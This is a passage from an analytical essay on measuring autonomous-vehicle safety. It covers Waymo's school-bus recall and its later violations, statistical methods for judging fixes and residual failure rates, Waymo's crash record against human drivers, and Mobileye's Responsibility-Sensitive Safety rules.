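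In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman doubted the explanation that the cars stopped and then drove on for a different reason: in many of the videos, the car did not visibly stop or even slow down. Austin's director of school transport, Kris Hafezizadeh, also said that some cars drove past without stopping. Waymo could therefore have fixed the defect it described and still had cars driving past school buses.

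### Violations after the update

Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November that software updates were in place to resolve the issue. The district replied that five violations had happened since. But Waymo only started installing the update on 5 November and finished on 17 November, three days after the last of the five violations. All five may have involved cars still running the old software, so they were weaker evidence against the update than they seemed.

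That excuse no longer applied by 1 December, when a Waymo car passed a bus that had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*.

Early that month the district offered Waymo its buses and a parking lot. They worked together for four hours, with two Waymo cars and seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo said the day was for collecting data on various light patterns and conditions. Such data would help most if the cars had trouble recognising an active school bus, but the recall papers describe a different problem. Hafezizadeh told School Transportation News that another two or three violations followed. The Independent reported one on 19 December, nine days after Waymo filed the recall.

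A violation on 12 January 2026 was caused by a remote assistant's wrong answer, which no change to the stopping rule would have prevented. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. The bus was picking up students on a road with two lanes in each direction and a center turning lane. The Waymo car, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop, and it sent a question to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human-driven cars also passed the bus.

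The software had worked correctly until it requested help. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, but a fix for this case would have to address the assistant's mistake, or the way the car acted on it while the stop arms were still out. The agency is also investigating a violation two days later involving a bus on a special-needs route.

The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the district's police had issued Waymo 25 tickets between August and 9 March, and that Waymo had paid every one on time. Another violation followed on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026).

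EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* reported that in November 2026 NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened the recall query. The agency will judge the remedy and look for the causes of the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. This and NHTSA's finding that most incidents came after the update could both be true if the violations continued through the winter and then stopped.

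### How many quiet weeks are enough

Suppose violations happen independently at an average rate of λ per school week. The probability of seeing none in t weeks is

$$P(0)=e^{-\lambda t}$$

At Austin's earlier rate of 1.5 incidents a week, the probability of two weeks without an incident is e⁻³, or about 5%, even if the fix did nothing. Two such weeks are therefore just enough to suggest, at the usual 95% confidence level, that something has changed, but not enough to establish that the problem is nearly gone.

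Statisticians use the same calculation in reverse and call it the rule of three. After t weeks without an event, we can be 95% confident that the true weekly rate is below about 3/t, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. Showing that the rate has fallen by 90%, from 1.5 to 0.15 a week, therefore takes 3/0.15 = 20 school weeks without an event.

| Reduction to show | Rate to rule out, per week | Quiet school weeks needed |
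|---|---|---|
| Any reduction | 1.5 | 2 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 4 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 20 |
| 99% | 0.015 | 200 |

Two hundred school weeks is more than five school years. The test is also harder to pass than it looks from the table. A fix that removed exactly 90% of violations would still leave 0.15 a week, or an average of three in 20 weeks, so it would have only a 5% chance of going 20 weeks without one. A fix that removed 99% would have a 74% chance. If one violation occurs during the test, reaching the same conclusion takes about 32 weeks instead of 20.

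Austin had about five school weeks between 17 November and 14 January, allowing three weeks for Thanksgiving and Christmas. At the old rate, there would have been seven or eight violations in that time. There were six, five that took the district's total from 19 to 24 and one more on 14 January. If the update had made no difference, there would still have been a 38% chance of six or fewer.

The November update may have helped, since six violations would not be very surprising if it had halved the rate. But if it had cut the rate by 90%, the chance of six or more would have been about one in 8,000, so the update did not come close to solving the problem.

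Something did change after mid-January. The district had counted 24 violations before the one on 14 January, and its total was still 25 on 9 March, so there were apparently no others in about seven school weeks. At the old rate there would have been ten or eleven, and the chance of having none would have been about one in 36,000.

Waymo says it has received no citations since March. If Austin's summer break ran from late May to mid-August, that period covers another 20 or so school weeks, roughly the number needed to show a 90% reduction. This is good evidence that the cars now pass far fewer school buses in Austin, assuming the claim is right and the cameras kept working. But the improvement came two months after Waymo had finished installing the recall's remedy, so it is poor evidence that the remedy was adequate. Later software, better instructions for remote assistants or a change in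 where the cars drove could each have caused the improvement.

### Holidays, fleets and tickets

Measuring a fix like this one by calendar time makes it look better than it is, because school buses don't run all year. There were almost 33 weeks between 25 March and 9 November 2026, but in about twelve of them there were no school buses to pass. A company that finished an update just before Christmas could truthfully report two weeks without a violation, even though no school buses had been running to test the update.

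Waymo's driverless fleet grew from 3,067 cars to 4,488 in the year after the update. If its Austin fleet grew in proportion, the old software would have produced about 2.2 violations a week by the end of that year, and 20 weeks without a violation would be stronger evidence that the fix worked than the table implies. The evidence would be weaker if Waymo steered its cars away from school bus routes. That would protect children just as well while it lasted, but the software would rarely have encountered a school bus.

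The better measure is violations per encounter with a stopped bus. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered one. It also asked which software version was running in each incident, whether remote assistants were involved, and what tests and simulations Waymo had carried out. Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) that Waymo had until 20 January to respond.

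Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said its cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week across the country, according to Education Week (2026). With that much data, Waymo could check a fix much faster than Austin can. To show with 95% confidence that its cars fail in fewer than one encounter in 10,000, it would need 30,000 encounters in a row without a failure, which might take a few months. It would have to find its own violations, though. It evidently can find some, since its monitoring picked up the 22 September event, which never led to a citation.

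Citations are useful because they do not depend on Waymo. In Austin, cameras on school buses automatically send possible violations to the company BusPatrol, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, and the district's police issue the tickets. But a city without cameras on its buses will issue very few citations, however its robotaxis drive. This may be why the public figures do not match NHTSA's. Austin recorded 19 violations before the update was complete and about seven after, whereas NHTSA said that most of the incidents it knew of happened after it. The agency probably has reports from elsewhere.

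Counting citations also treats a car that creeps past a stopped school bus beside an empty pavement the same as one that drives on while a student is in the road. Counting injury crashes would distinguish the two, but they are far too rare to test a fix for school buses. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that Waymo answered its critics by saying it had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, but cars with that record could still be bad at waiting for school buses.

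Waymo's 200 cars in Austin had 24 violations, or 12 for every 100 cars, while Koopman put the figure for human drivers at about 1%. This comparison exaggerates the gap because a Waymo car drives perhaps four or five times as far as a typical private car. NHTSA estimated in October that 2,000 Waymo cars were driving two million miles a week, or 1,000 miles each. Per mile, Waymo's violation rate would be two or three times the human rate, rather than twelve times.

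Hafezizadeh also argued that people learn better from tickets, because about 98% of drivers ticketed in the first semester did not get a second one. But if only about 1% of drivers get a ticket, nearly everyone would avoid a second one without learning anything. The total number of violations is better evidence, and he said that in Austin it fell from between 10,000 and 12,000 a year before the cameras to a little over 7,000.

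Koopman's practical advice is sounder than his arithmetic. He wanted Waymo to treat stopped school buses as outside its operational design domain until it could prove it had solved the problem. Its cars could have avoided bus stops at the scheduled times, or carried safety drivers near them. Safety drivers would have let Waymo keep collecting evidence about the software without relying on it to protect the children. Waiting 20 weeks to see whether a driverless car fails again exposes the public to the risk of the test.

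### Tesla's Autopilot recall

A regulator does not always have to wait for a crash count to judge whether a fix worked. Tesla's recall of December 2023 followed a long investigation of Autopilot, in which NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones where foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a part. Tesla's software update made the warnings to inattentive drivers more prominent and added further checks on their attention.

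NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 and immediately opened a recall query into the update. By early May it had identified 20 crashes involving cars that had received it. Twenty crashes among the roughly two million recalled cars are weak evidence of whether the update helped, because the number expected without it depends on how far people drove with Autopilot on. But NHTSA had also tested updated cars and looked at how the remedy worked. Owners had to opt in to part of it, and drivers could easily reverse that part.

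That objection does not depend on crash statistics. If drivers can switch off a safeguard against inattention, those who most need it may be the ones who switch it off. Checking the design like this can show within days that a fix is inadequate, but not that it is good enough. NHTSA had still not published a conclusion in late 2025, well past its eight-month target.

### Testing before release

Developers also test a fix before it reaches the road. The most direct way is to replay the failure by feeding the car's recorded sensor data to the new software and seeing whether it makes a different decision. In a school bus case, they would check that the new version stays stopped at the moment when the old one started moving.

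Replay becomes less reliable once the new software acts differently from the old. If the original car drove off but the new software keeps it stopped, the later recordings show the street from positions the stopped car would never reach. The recorded traffic also doesn't react to the change, so a driver who followed the original car would appear to drive straight through the stopped one. Engineers therefore have to build a simulation in which other road users respond and the sensors show the scene from the car's new position. The result then depends partly on how realistic the simulated drivers are.

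A successful replay shows that the fix works on one recording. To learn more, engineers can vary the scene by moving the bus to the far side of the road, adding lanes, hiding the stop arm behind a truck, or putting an impatient driver behind the car. The December session in Austin did this physically, with different buses and light patterns. But a few dozen staged encounters can only expose frequent failures. By the rule of three, 50 encounters without a failure would still be compatible with a 6% failure rate.

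A fix can also break something that used to work. To catch this, developers run regression tests, which repeat a collection of old scenarios on every new version and flag any that the previous version handled but the new one does not. After an incident, engineers add it to the collection so that the tests will detect any later change that brings the fault back.

The August release shows what such tests have to catch. Waymo changed the way its cars predicted other road users, and a feature it had not changed began sending cars past school buses. An engineer who tested only the predictions might have found that they had improved on average. Even a test with a school bus could have missed the fault if it ended once the car had stopped, because the car's mistake was to set off again. The test had to run until the bus had folded in its stop arm.

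The November update also needed to be checked for the opposite mistake. Waymo had a reason for making its cars clear the way, and a car that is now more likely to stay put might also do so in front of an ambulance. A regression suite for this fix should include emergency vehicles that need to get past as well as school buses. Waymo reported that it had validated the update successfully before installing it, but the violations that followed suggest that its tests left out some of the ways a car can end up passing a bus, such as a wrong answer from a remote assistant.

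### Old miles and new software

Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, one month before the faulty release. Koopman argued that such a record is weak evidence about the current software, because the cars drove most of those miles on other versions. He suspected that Waymo had made a major change to end-to-end learning, but admitted he was speculating. His argument does not depend on that suspicion, because by Waymo's own account a new version lost an ability that the cars had seemed to have.

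If a car had driven 100 million miles on unchanged software without a certain kind of serious failure, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that the failure happens less than once in 33 million miles. The fleet drove about 14 million miles between mid-September and early November, at two million miles a week, mostly on the August release. Taken alone, that distance without a failure would support only a rate below about once in 5 million miles, at the same confidence.

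Some of the miles driven before an update can still count as evidence after it. A change to how the car predicts other drivers does not affect how well its brakes work, and most of its behaviour on an empty road will probably stay the same. But an engineer who wants to count the old miles has to argue that the change did not affect the relevant behaviour, and in August the change affected a feature that nobody had edited. The argument is even harder to make after retraining a neural network.

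A developer that releases new software every few weeks can correct known faults quickly. But even if every patch is an improvement, no version stays on the road long enough for the developer to measure how often it fails in rare and serious ways.

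## Estimating how many failures remain

A developer that has fixed every failure it has seen still needs to know the residual failure rate, the number of failures per mile to expect from then on. A simple model shows what this rate depends on, and why the same amount of patching can greatly reduce it in one fleet but barely change it in another.

### Two fleets with the same failure rate

Suppose a car can fail in many distinct ways, and type i occurs at random, on average rᵢ times per mile. Suppose also that engineers fix each type perfectly as soon as it has occurred once. By the same reasoning as for the quiet school weeks in Austin, the chance that type i has not yet occurred after n miles is e^(−rᵢn). In that case it still adds its full rate to the total, and otherwise it adds nothing. The expected residual rate is therefore

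$$R(n)=\sum_i r_i\,e^{-r_i n}$$

The two fleets below are imaginary, with numbers chosen only for illustration. Both start at one failure per 10,000 miles and drive 5 million miles.

| | Short-tailed fleet | Long-tailed fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Types of failure | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Rate of each type | 1 per million miles | 1 per 10 billion miles |
| Expected fixes | About 99 | About 500 |
| Share of the failure rate removed | 99.3% | 0.05% |
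| Miles per failure afterwards | About 1.5 million | About 10,005 |

The long-tailed fleet's engineers make five times as many repairs, and every repair works, but the failure rate falls too little for any passenger to notice. Halving it would take about 7 billion miles of driving and half a million repairs.

Koopman made this argument in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), warning that a heavy tail of surprises could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by simply driving, failing and fixing. His slides for a NASA workshop that October, *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), give an example with larger numbers. A car meets one unsafe surprise per million miles, and its developer tests it for a billion miles. If there are 100 equally common kinds of surprise, each turns up about ten times and the developer can, with luck, fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, only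 about 1% turn up, and the developer hits the ceiling because fixing those raises the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to only 1.01 million. Koopman rightly put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on the next slide, because he had shown what such a tail would do but had not measured one.

### Tails between the extremes

Real failures presumably range from common to extremely rare. One way to model that is a power law, in which the k-th most common type occurs at a rate of c/kˢ, where c is a constant and s is greater than 1. After n miles, the fleet has probably met most of the types that occur more often than once in n miles, and few of the others. The boundary lies where c/kˢ = 1/n, which is at k = (cn)^(1/s). Adding up the rates of all the types beyond the boundary gives, for large n,

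$$R(n)\propto n^{-(1-1/s)}$$

Patching never stops helping under this law, but the effort needed for each further gain depends heavily on s, where a smaller s means a heavier tail.

| s | Miles needed to halve the rate | Miles needed to cut it tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.8 times as many | 32 times as many |
| 2 | 4 times | 100 times |
| 1.5 | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| 1.25 | 32 times | 100,000 times |

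A developer can make real progress by growing its fleet if s = 2, but would need another method if s = 1.25.

Some evidence suggests that driving follows laws of this kind. In *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) report that a shifted power law describes the random variation in how both people and automated cars drive, including the rare extremes. But they fitted the law to driving behaviour, and how often a car brakes unusually hard is different from how many separate faults its software contains, so we can't get s from their result.

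### Counting what has happened once

The residual rate looks impossible to estimate, because it concerns failures that have not happened. Statisticians have a way round this called the Good-Turing estimate, after I. J. Good and Alan Turing. The expected number of types that occur exactly once in n miles is the sum of rᵢn·e^(−rᵢn), which is simply n times the residual rate. If N₁ is the number of types seen exactly once, then

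$$R(n)\approx\frac{N_1}{n}$$

After 5 million miles, the short-tailed fleet should have three or four types of failure that have occurred only once, because most of its 100 types have occurred several times. Dividing by the miles driven gives about 0.7 failures per million miles. The long-tailed fleet should have about 500 such types, which account for nearly all the failures it has ever had, and the same calculation gives one failure per 10,000 miles. Both estimates are correct, and neither requires knowing how many types exist.

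Patching distorts the count, however, because a fault stops recurring once engineers fix it. A log of actual failures will therefore contain almost every type exactly once, whether the tail is short or long. The formula would put the short-tailed fleet's residual rate about 30 times too high if applied to such a log. A developer instead has to count how often the cars meet situations that would have caused each old failure, for example by running the old software on new recordings.

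The estimate also depends on what counts as a type of failure. An engineer who files every layout of cones separately will see only single events, but will see repeats if they are all filed under "construction zone". The most useful grouping puts together failures that one fix would prevent, but it is hard to know which those are until the fix has been made.

The model also assumes that failures arrive independently. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, an excerpt from a paper by Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), says they may not, because every car in a fleet has the same software defects, and a flood, Halloween costumes or a clock change can trigger a defect in many cars at once. The formula assumes that each type of failure happens only once before it is repaired, but the two Waymo cars that hit the same towed pickup did so before a fix was possible.

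### Fixes that fail

Perfect repair is the most generous of these assumptions. Suppose instead that each attempted fix works with probability p, and that engineers try again whenever the failure recurs. The residual rate becomes

$$R(n)=\sum_i r_i\,e^{-p\,r_i n}$$

If half of all fixes fail, the short-tailed fleet still has about 8% of its original failure rate after 5 million miles, instead of 0.7%, and needs another 5 million miles to reach 0.7%. Doubling the distance is tolerable if the developer notices each recurrence and tries again. If the developer tries to fix each problem only once, the failure rate never falls below about half the original, however far the fleet drives.

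A new fault cancels a larger share of the progress when the tail is long. The long-tailed fleet's 500 repairs together remove one failure per 20 million miles. If just one of those software changes introduces a fault that shows up once per 10 million miles, the cars end up less safe than before. The same fault would cancel only about 0.1% of the short-tailed fleet's gain. A new fault that common would turn up fairly soon, as the one in Waymo's August 2025 software did, but until then the long-tailed fleet would be slightly less safe than if no repairs had been made.

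### The curse of rarity

Koopman's argument assumes that engineers can learn everything they need from a single encounter. Henry Liu and Shuo Feng, of the University of Michigan, focus on how little a learning system learns from the encounters it has. In *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), they describe safety-critical events as so improbable that most driving data contain almost no information about them.

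They show this with the way a neural network learns. Each sample of driving data suggests a small adjustment X to the network's parameters, and training follows the average of these suggestions. Suppose that ordinary driving contributes nothing useful on average, so that the whole signal comes from critical events, which make up a fraction ρ of the samples. Call the average over all n samples μ₁. Call μ₂ the same sum with every ordinary sample set to zero. Both have the right expected value, but the ordinary samples still add noise to μ₁, and Liu and Feng prove that

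$$\mathrm{Var}(\mu_1)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_2)$$

If one sample in a million is critical, averaging over all samples gives at least a million times the variance, so the developer would need at least a million times as much data for the same precision.

The proof assumes that ordinary samples are as noisy as critical ones, which Liu and Feng think is most likely at the beginning of training. A network that already handles empty roads well should change little when trained on more of them, so the penalty is probably less severe later on. Discarding the ordinary samples doesn't fully solve the problem, because someone still has to drive or simulate the miles that produce the critical ones, and then recognise them. Training also requires near misses in which the network did the right thing, not just crashes.

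A car with a single remaining fault, which appears once per 100 million miles, would suffer from the curse of rarity without having a long tail. One good repair would remove the fault, but the developer would wait 100 million miles for an example and then drive several hundred million more to check the repair. The long-tailed fleet would hardly get safer even if its software learned perfectly from one example, because each example accounts for only a millionth of the problem. Liu and Feng believe that real driving combines rarity with the "curse of dimensionality", meaning that combinations of weather, roads and road users multiply faster than anyone can collect data on them.

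Rarity is the easier of the two to address, since a simulator can make rare events common. *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023), from Mcity, the University of Michigan's test centre, reported that simulated traffic trained to perform dangerous manoeuvres could reduce the miles needed for testing by 99.99%. This helps with dangers that bad driving can create, but does little for dangers missing from the simulator. Koopman likewise argues in his slides that simulation in general tests only what someone has thought of.

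### 275 million miles without a death

If a developer cannot count the remaining types, it can at least try to measure the overall rate of the worst outcome. Kalra and Paddock, researchers at the RAND Corporation, worked out in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far driverless cars would have to go to do this. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If R is the probability of driving one mile without a death, the probability of driving n such miles is Rⁿ, so the distance needed for confidence C is

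$$n=\frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R}=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-1.09\times10^{-8})}\approx 275\ \text{million miles}$$

This calculation also uses the rule of three. It gives the minimum, because it allows no deaths and shows only that the cars are no worse than human drivers. Other aims take longer, as the results at 95% confidence show.

| Aim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
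| Show a rate no higher than the human one, with no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Have an 80% chance of proving a rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover the first distance and about 500 years to cover the largest. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show their cars were safe through test driving before selling them.

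Ten years later, the distances no longer look absurd. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. That exceeds every figure for injuries and crashes and falls just short of the smallest one for deaths. But Waymo drove those miles while running a public taxi service, and the calculation was about proving the cars safe beforehand. The calculation also treats the fleet as one unchanging driver, whereas Waymo kept replacing the software.

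### Waymo against human drivers

Waymo compares its crashes over those 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta with those expected of average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. It counts every crash, regardless of fault.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
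| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Injury crashes were 93% less frequent for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists. Waymo announced in September 2026 that at least 841 people had avoided injury. It estimated that 841 injury crashes had not happened and assumed each would have injured one person.

The benchmark comes from police reports on the kinds of roads Waymo uses, excluding freeways, with extra weight for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Because people fail to report about 32% of injury crashes, Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries, which, if anything, understates its reduction in those.

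An independent study reached a similar result with older data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, examined crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). That was 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had in the same places, and injury crashes were 81% less frequent. The underlying paper, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did and were rear-ended 40% less often.

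IIHS found that results varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin. The Austin figure means very little because it is based on about 555,000 Waymo miles (Collision Repair Mag), and a human fleet would have had only two or three such crashes over that distance. The San Francisco figure is harder to explain, since Waymo's own data show 90% fewer injury crashes there. Streetsblog (2026) suggested that the difference may arise because crashes are not consistently reported to the police.

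Both comparisons have weaknesses that better counting would not remove. Jacobs noted in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on streets with limits under 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, which suggests that the cars were using slower streets. The data also leave out freeways, where Waymo had so much trouble with construction zones. Quartz (2026) pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. These weaknesses don't seem large enough to erase an 80% reduction in injuries on city streets, but they limit the finding to those streets.

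The data are too limited to show whether Waymo's cars kill people less often than human drivers do. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about three deaths in Waymo's 271 million miles, so even a record of no deaths would fall just short of showing, at 95% confidence, that Waymo was no worse. Waymo's hub counts deaths together with serious injuries. Waymo had about three such crashes, against an expected 58, and a 95% confidence interval based on Waymo's count puts the reduction between about 85% and 99%. It would be surprising if cars with that record killed people as often as human drivers do, but it is possible, because a few rare and violent failures could raise the number of deaths while hardly affecting the number of injuries.

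A better answer may come soon. If Waymo's true death rate were 80% below the national average, it would need to drive about 580 million miles to have a roughly 87% chance of proving that it beats the average. At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo has reported, it would reach that distance around the end of 2027. Kalra and Paddock's estimate of billions of miles applies to small improvements, and a large improvement takes far fewer miles to detect.

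### How far the replies hold

The weakest assumption in the argument against patching is that each fix removes only one type of failure. Suppose each fix in the long-tailed fleet covered 1,000 related types. The million types would then behave like 1,000 classes, each occurring once per 10 million miles, and 5 million miles of driving would remove 39% of the failure rate instead of 0.05%. If each fix covered 10,000 types, the long-tailed fleet would behave like the short-tailed one. The number of rare situations therefore matters less than how many of them a typical fix covers.

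The repairs already described differed in breadth. Uber's decision to keep an object's history must have covered a very large class of failures, while Waymo's June software for construction zones covered less than the company intended. Outsiders rarely see the tests on varied scenes that would show how broad a fix is.

The tail of rare failures may be finite, in which case enough driving would reveal them all. A developer can shorten the tail by restricting the operational design domain, the conditions in which the car is allowed to drive. A taxi that stays on dry city streets, for example, will not encounter black ice on a mountain pass. But each expansion of the domain lengthens the tail again. Koopman, Kane and Black note that a new region or season can leave a different set of edge cases unresolved, and Waymo has been adding cities and freeways quickly. Streets also change over time,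 as they did when electric scooters arrived in cities.

A better reply is that failures differ in how much harm they do. The measure that matters to the public is the sum of rᵢhᵢ, where hᵢ is the average harm from a failure of type i, and common situations may account for most of that sum. Waymo's breakdown of injury crashes supports this. Waymo would expect human drivers to have roughly 1,020 injury crashes, including 404 collisions between vehicles at intersections and 72 crashes involving no other vehicle. Its own cars had 15 and 2 of these, respectively. Waymo achieved these reductions by making its cars competent at ordinary driving, and nobody had to list strange situations. Nearly half of its cars' remaining injury crashes, 88 of about 182, are front-to-rear collisions, and the IIHS results suggest that in most of these another driver hit the Waymo.

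One version of the heavy-tail argument still holds despite this reply. As a developer deals with the common failures, rare ones make up a growing share of those left. A correlated failure, such as a whole fleet misreading the same flood, could also do more harm in an hour than years of minor collisions.

Human drivers also have long tails of rare failures, and a fleet only has to be safer than they are to save lives. Nidhi Kalra, who co-wrote the 275-million-mile calculation, later argued that introducing cars when they were merely better than the average driver could save hundreds of thousands of lives, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They're Perfected, Report Says*. The formula for the residual rate is consistent with this view. A heavy tail makes the rate hard to lower, but the formula doesn't determine how high the rate is to begin with,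 so Koopman's ceiling could be far above or far below human performance.

In 2022 Liu and Feng thought the ceiling on the safety that patching could achieve was below the level of the average American driver. They estimated that this driver had about 1.9 crashes per million miles, while the best automated cars had about 20 disengagements, in which the test driver or the system ends automated driving. They inferred that the cars were more than ten times worse. This was a poor comparison even then, because a disengagement is usually not a crash. Waymo's later record on city streets shows that, for injury crashes, any ceiling is well above the average driver's level of safety. Waymo achieved this partly by choosing its streets, sensors and safety procedures in advance, so its record is little evidence of how far patching could improve a badly designed car.

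The average driver may also be too low a standard, since it includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Kalra and Paddock cite figures showing that 41% of fatal crashes involved alcohol impairment. Assuming drunk drivers cover few of the miles, excluding those crashes would lower the human rate to about 0.64 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would then need about 470 million miles without a death to show that it matches that rate. Whether this comparison is fairer depends on which drivers the cars replace. Taxis that take people home from bars, for example, replace some drunk driving.

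### What the recalls can show about the tail

Koopman has written that recent recalls make it feel "like we might be losing" to edge cases, which describes an impression more than a measurement. A long tail of rare failures would produce a growing list of recalls, but so would a growing fleet without a long tail, because a company that doubles its mileage meets each kind of failure twice as often per month.

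Waymo's recalls look less alarming when measured per mile, but the trend is no clearer. The company filed three recalls over roughly its first 100 million miles and three more over the next 171 million. At an unchanged rate per mile, the later period would have had about five. Three or fewer would happen by chance about a quarter of the time, so the difference is not evidence that few failures remain.

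Waymo's eight recalls up to November 2026 allow a Good-Turing estimate. Two concern freeway closures and the other six each concern a different problem, so N₁, the number of types seen once, is 6. If Waymo had driven about 350 million miles by then, it should expect a new kind of recall every 58 million miles, or about every 15 weeks at its reported pace. This is at best a rough guide to future recalls. Fixing a fault after its first appearance inflates N₁, and the recalls leave out faults that Waymo fixed in routine releases. The estimate also doesn't measure how serious the next fault will be.

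The subjects of the recalls are more informative than their number. Most involved ordinary road hazards, such as telephone poles and floodwater, even if the details of each incident were odd. Waymo's most visible problems have so far been relatively common ones, which patching handles best and which a designer could have listed in advance. There could still be a heavy tail of rare failures, because a fleet tends to meet its more frequent failures first. To learn about the rarer ones, outsiders would need Waymo to publish how often its cars meet situations that no earlier version had handled, and whether that rate falls as the miles accumulate.

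## Checking every manoeuvre against general safety rules

A patch covers a past failure and, at best, others like it, but a rule that holds in every situation would also cover failures nobody has met yet. Mobileye, which supplies carmakers with driver-assistance technology, published a set of such rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in 2017.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, aimed for at most one death per billion hours of driving, a thousand times better than the human rate they assumed. Demonstrating this through test driving would take about 30 billion miles on unchanged planning software. Their human rate works out to one death per 30 million miles, about three times the official figure, but correcting it only increases the required distance. They proposed instead to prove mathematically that the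 planner never causes a crash, and to use test data only for the sensors.

### Five rules and a definition of blame

RSS is a mathematical version of five common-sense driving rules. A car must not hit another from behind or cut in recklessly. It must not insist on its right of way when someone else has failed to yield. It must take care where its view is limited, and it must avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another.

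Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted these rules to match how people understand the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. They also wanted the rules to let the car drive briskly enough not to block traffic, and they wanted engineers to be able to prove that a car follows them.

RSS is meant to guarantee that the car will never cause a crash. The car can still be hit, because a car with others on every side cannot stop them from driving into it, and the only way to rule this out is not to drive. Two cars are in a dangerous situation when they are too close both lengthwise and sideways. Each then has a defined duty, called the proper response, which usually means braking or ending a sideways drift. A road user who fails in this duty is responsible for any crash that follows. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that, within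 their model, no crashes would happen if everyone complied.

Avoiding blame is a narrower goal than avoiding injury. Under RSS, a Waymo car would usually not be responsible when another driver hits it from behind, as probably happens in many of the fleet's remaining injury crashes, but its passengers' injuries would be just as serious.

### The safe following distance

The rule against hitting a car from behind is the easiest to write down. Suppose the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it ever will. The rear car needs a moment to respond, and in the worst case it speeds up during that moment before it brakes. The gap is safe if the rear car still stops in time. The smallest safe gap is

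$$d_{\min}=\left[v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a_{\text{max,accel}}\,\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho\,a_{\text{max,accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}}\right]_+$$

v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car may accelerate at no more than a_max,accel, and it must then brake at no less than a_min,brake. The front car is assumed to brake at no more than a_max,brake. The small plus sign means a negative result counts as zero. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers while responding, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

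Take two cars at 20 m/s (45 mph), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of up to 2 m/s², braking of at least 4 m/s² by the rear car and at most 8 m/s² by the front car. Then

$$d_{\min}=10+0.25+\frac{21^2}{8}-\frac{20^2}{16}\approx 40\ \text{metres}$$

or about two seconds of driving. The answer depends heavily on the assumed braking.

| Front car's hardest braking (m/s²) | Rear car's least braking (m/s²) | Safe gap |
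|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 15 m |
| 6 | 4 | 32 m |
| 8 | 4 | 40 m |
| Unlimited | 4 | 65 m |
| 8 | 6 | 22 m |
| 8 | 8 | 13 m |

While the gap is safe, the car's planner may choose any manoeuvre. When the gap shrinks to the limit, the car has ρ seconds to respond and must then brake until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The limit leaves just enough room to do this without a collision, and the next time the gap shrinks, the car again starts from a safe gap. By induction, the car never hits the one in front as long as the assumptions hold. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of the method, points out that the car can therefore check a condition now instead of having to predict whether it will crash later. The car calculates the limit separately for each nearby vehicle and obeys the strictest one.

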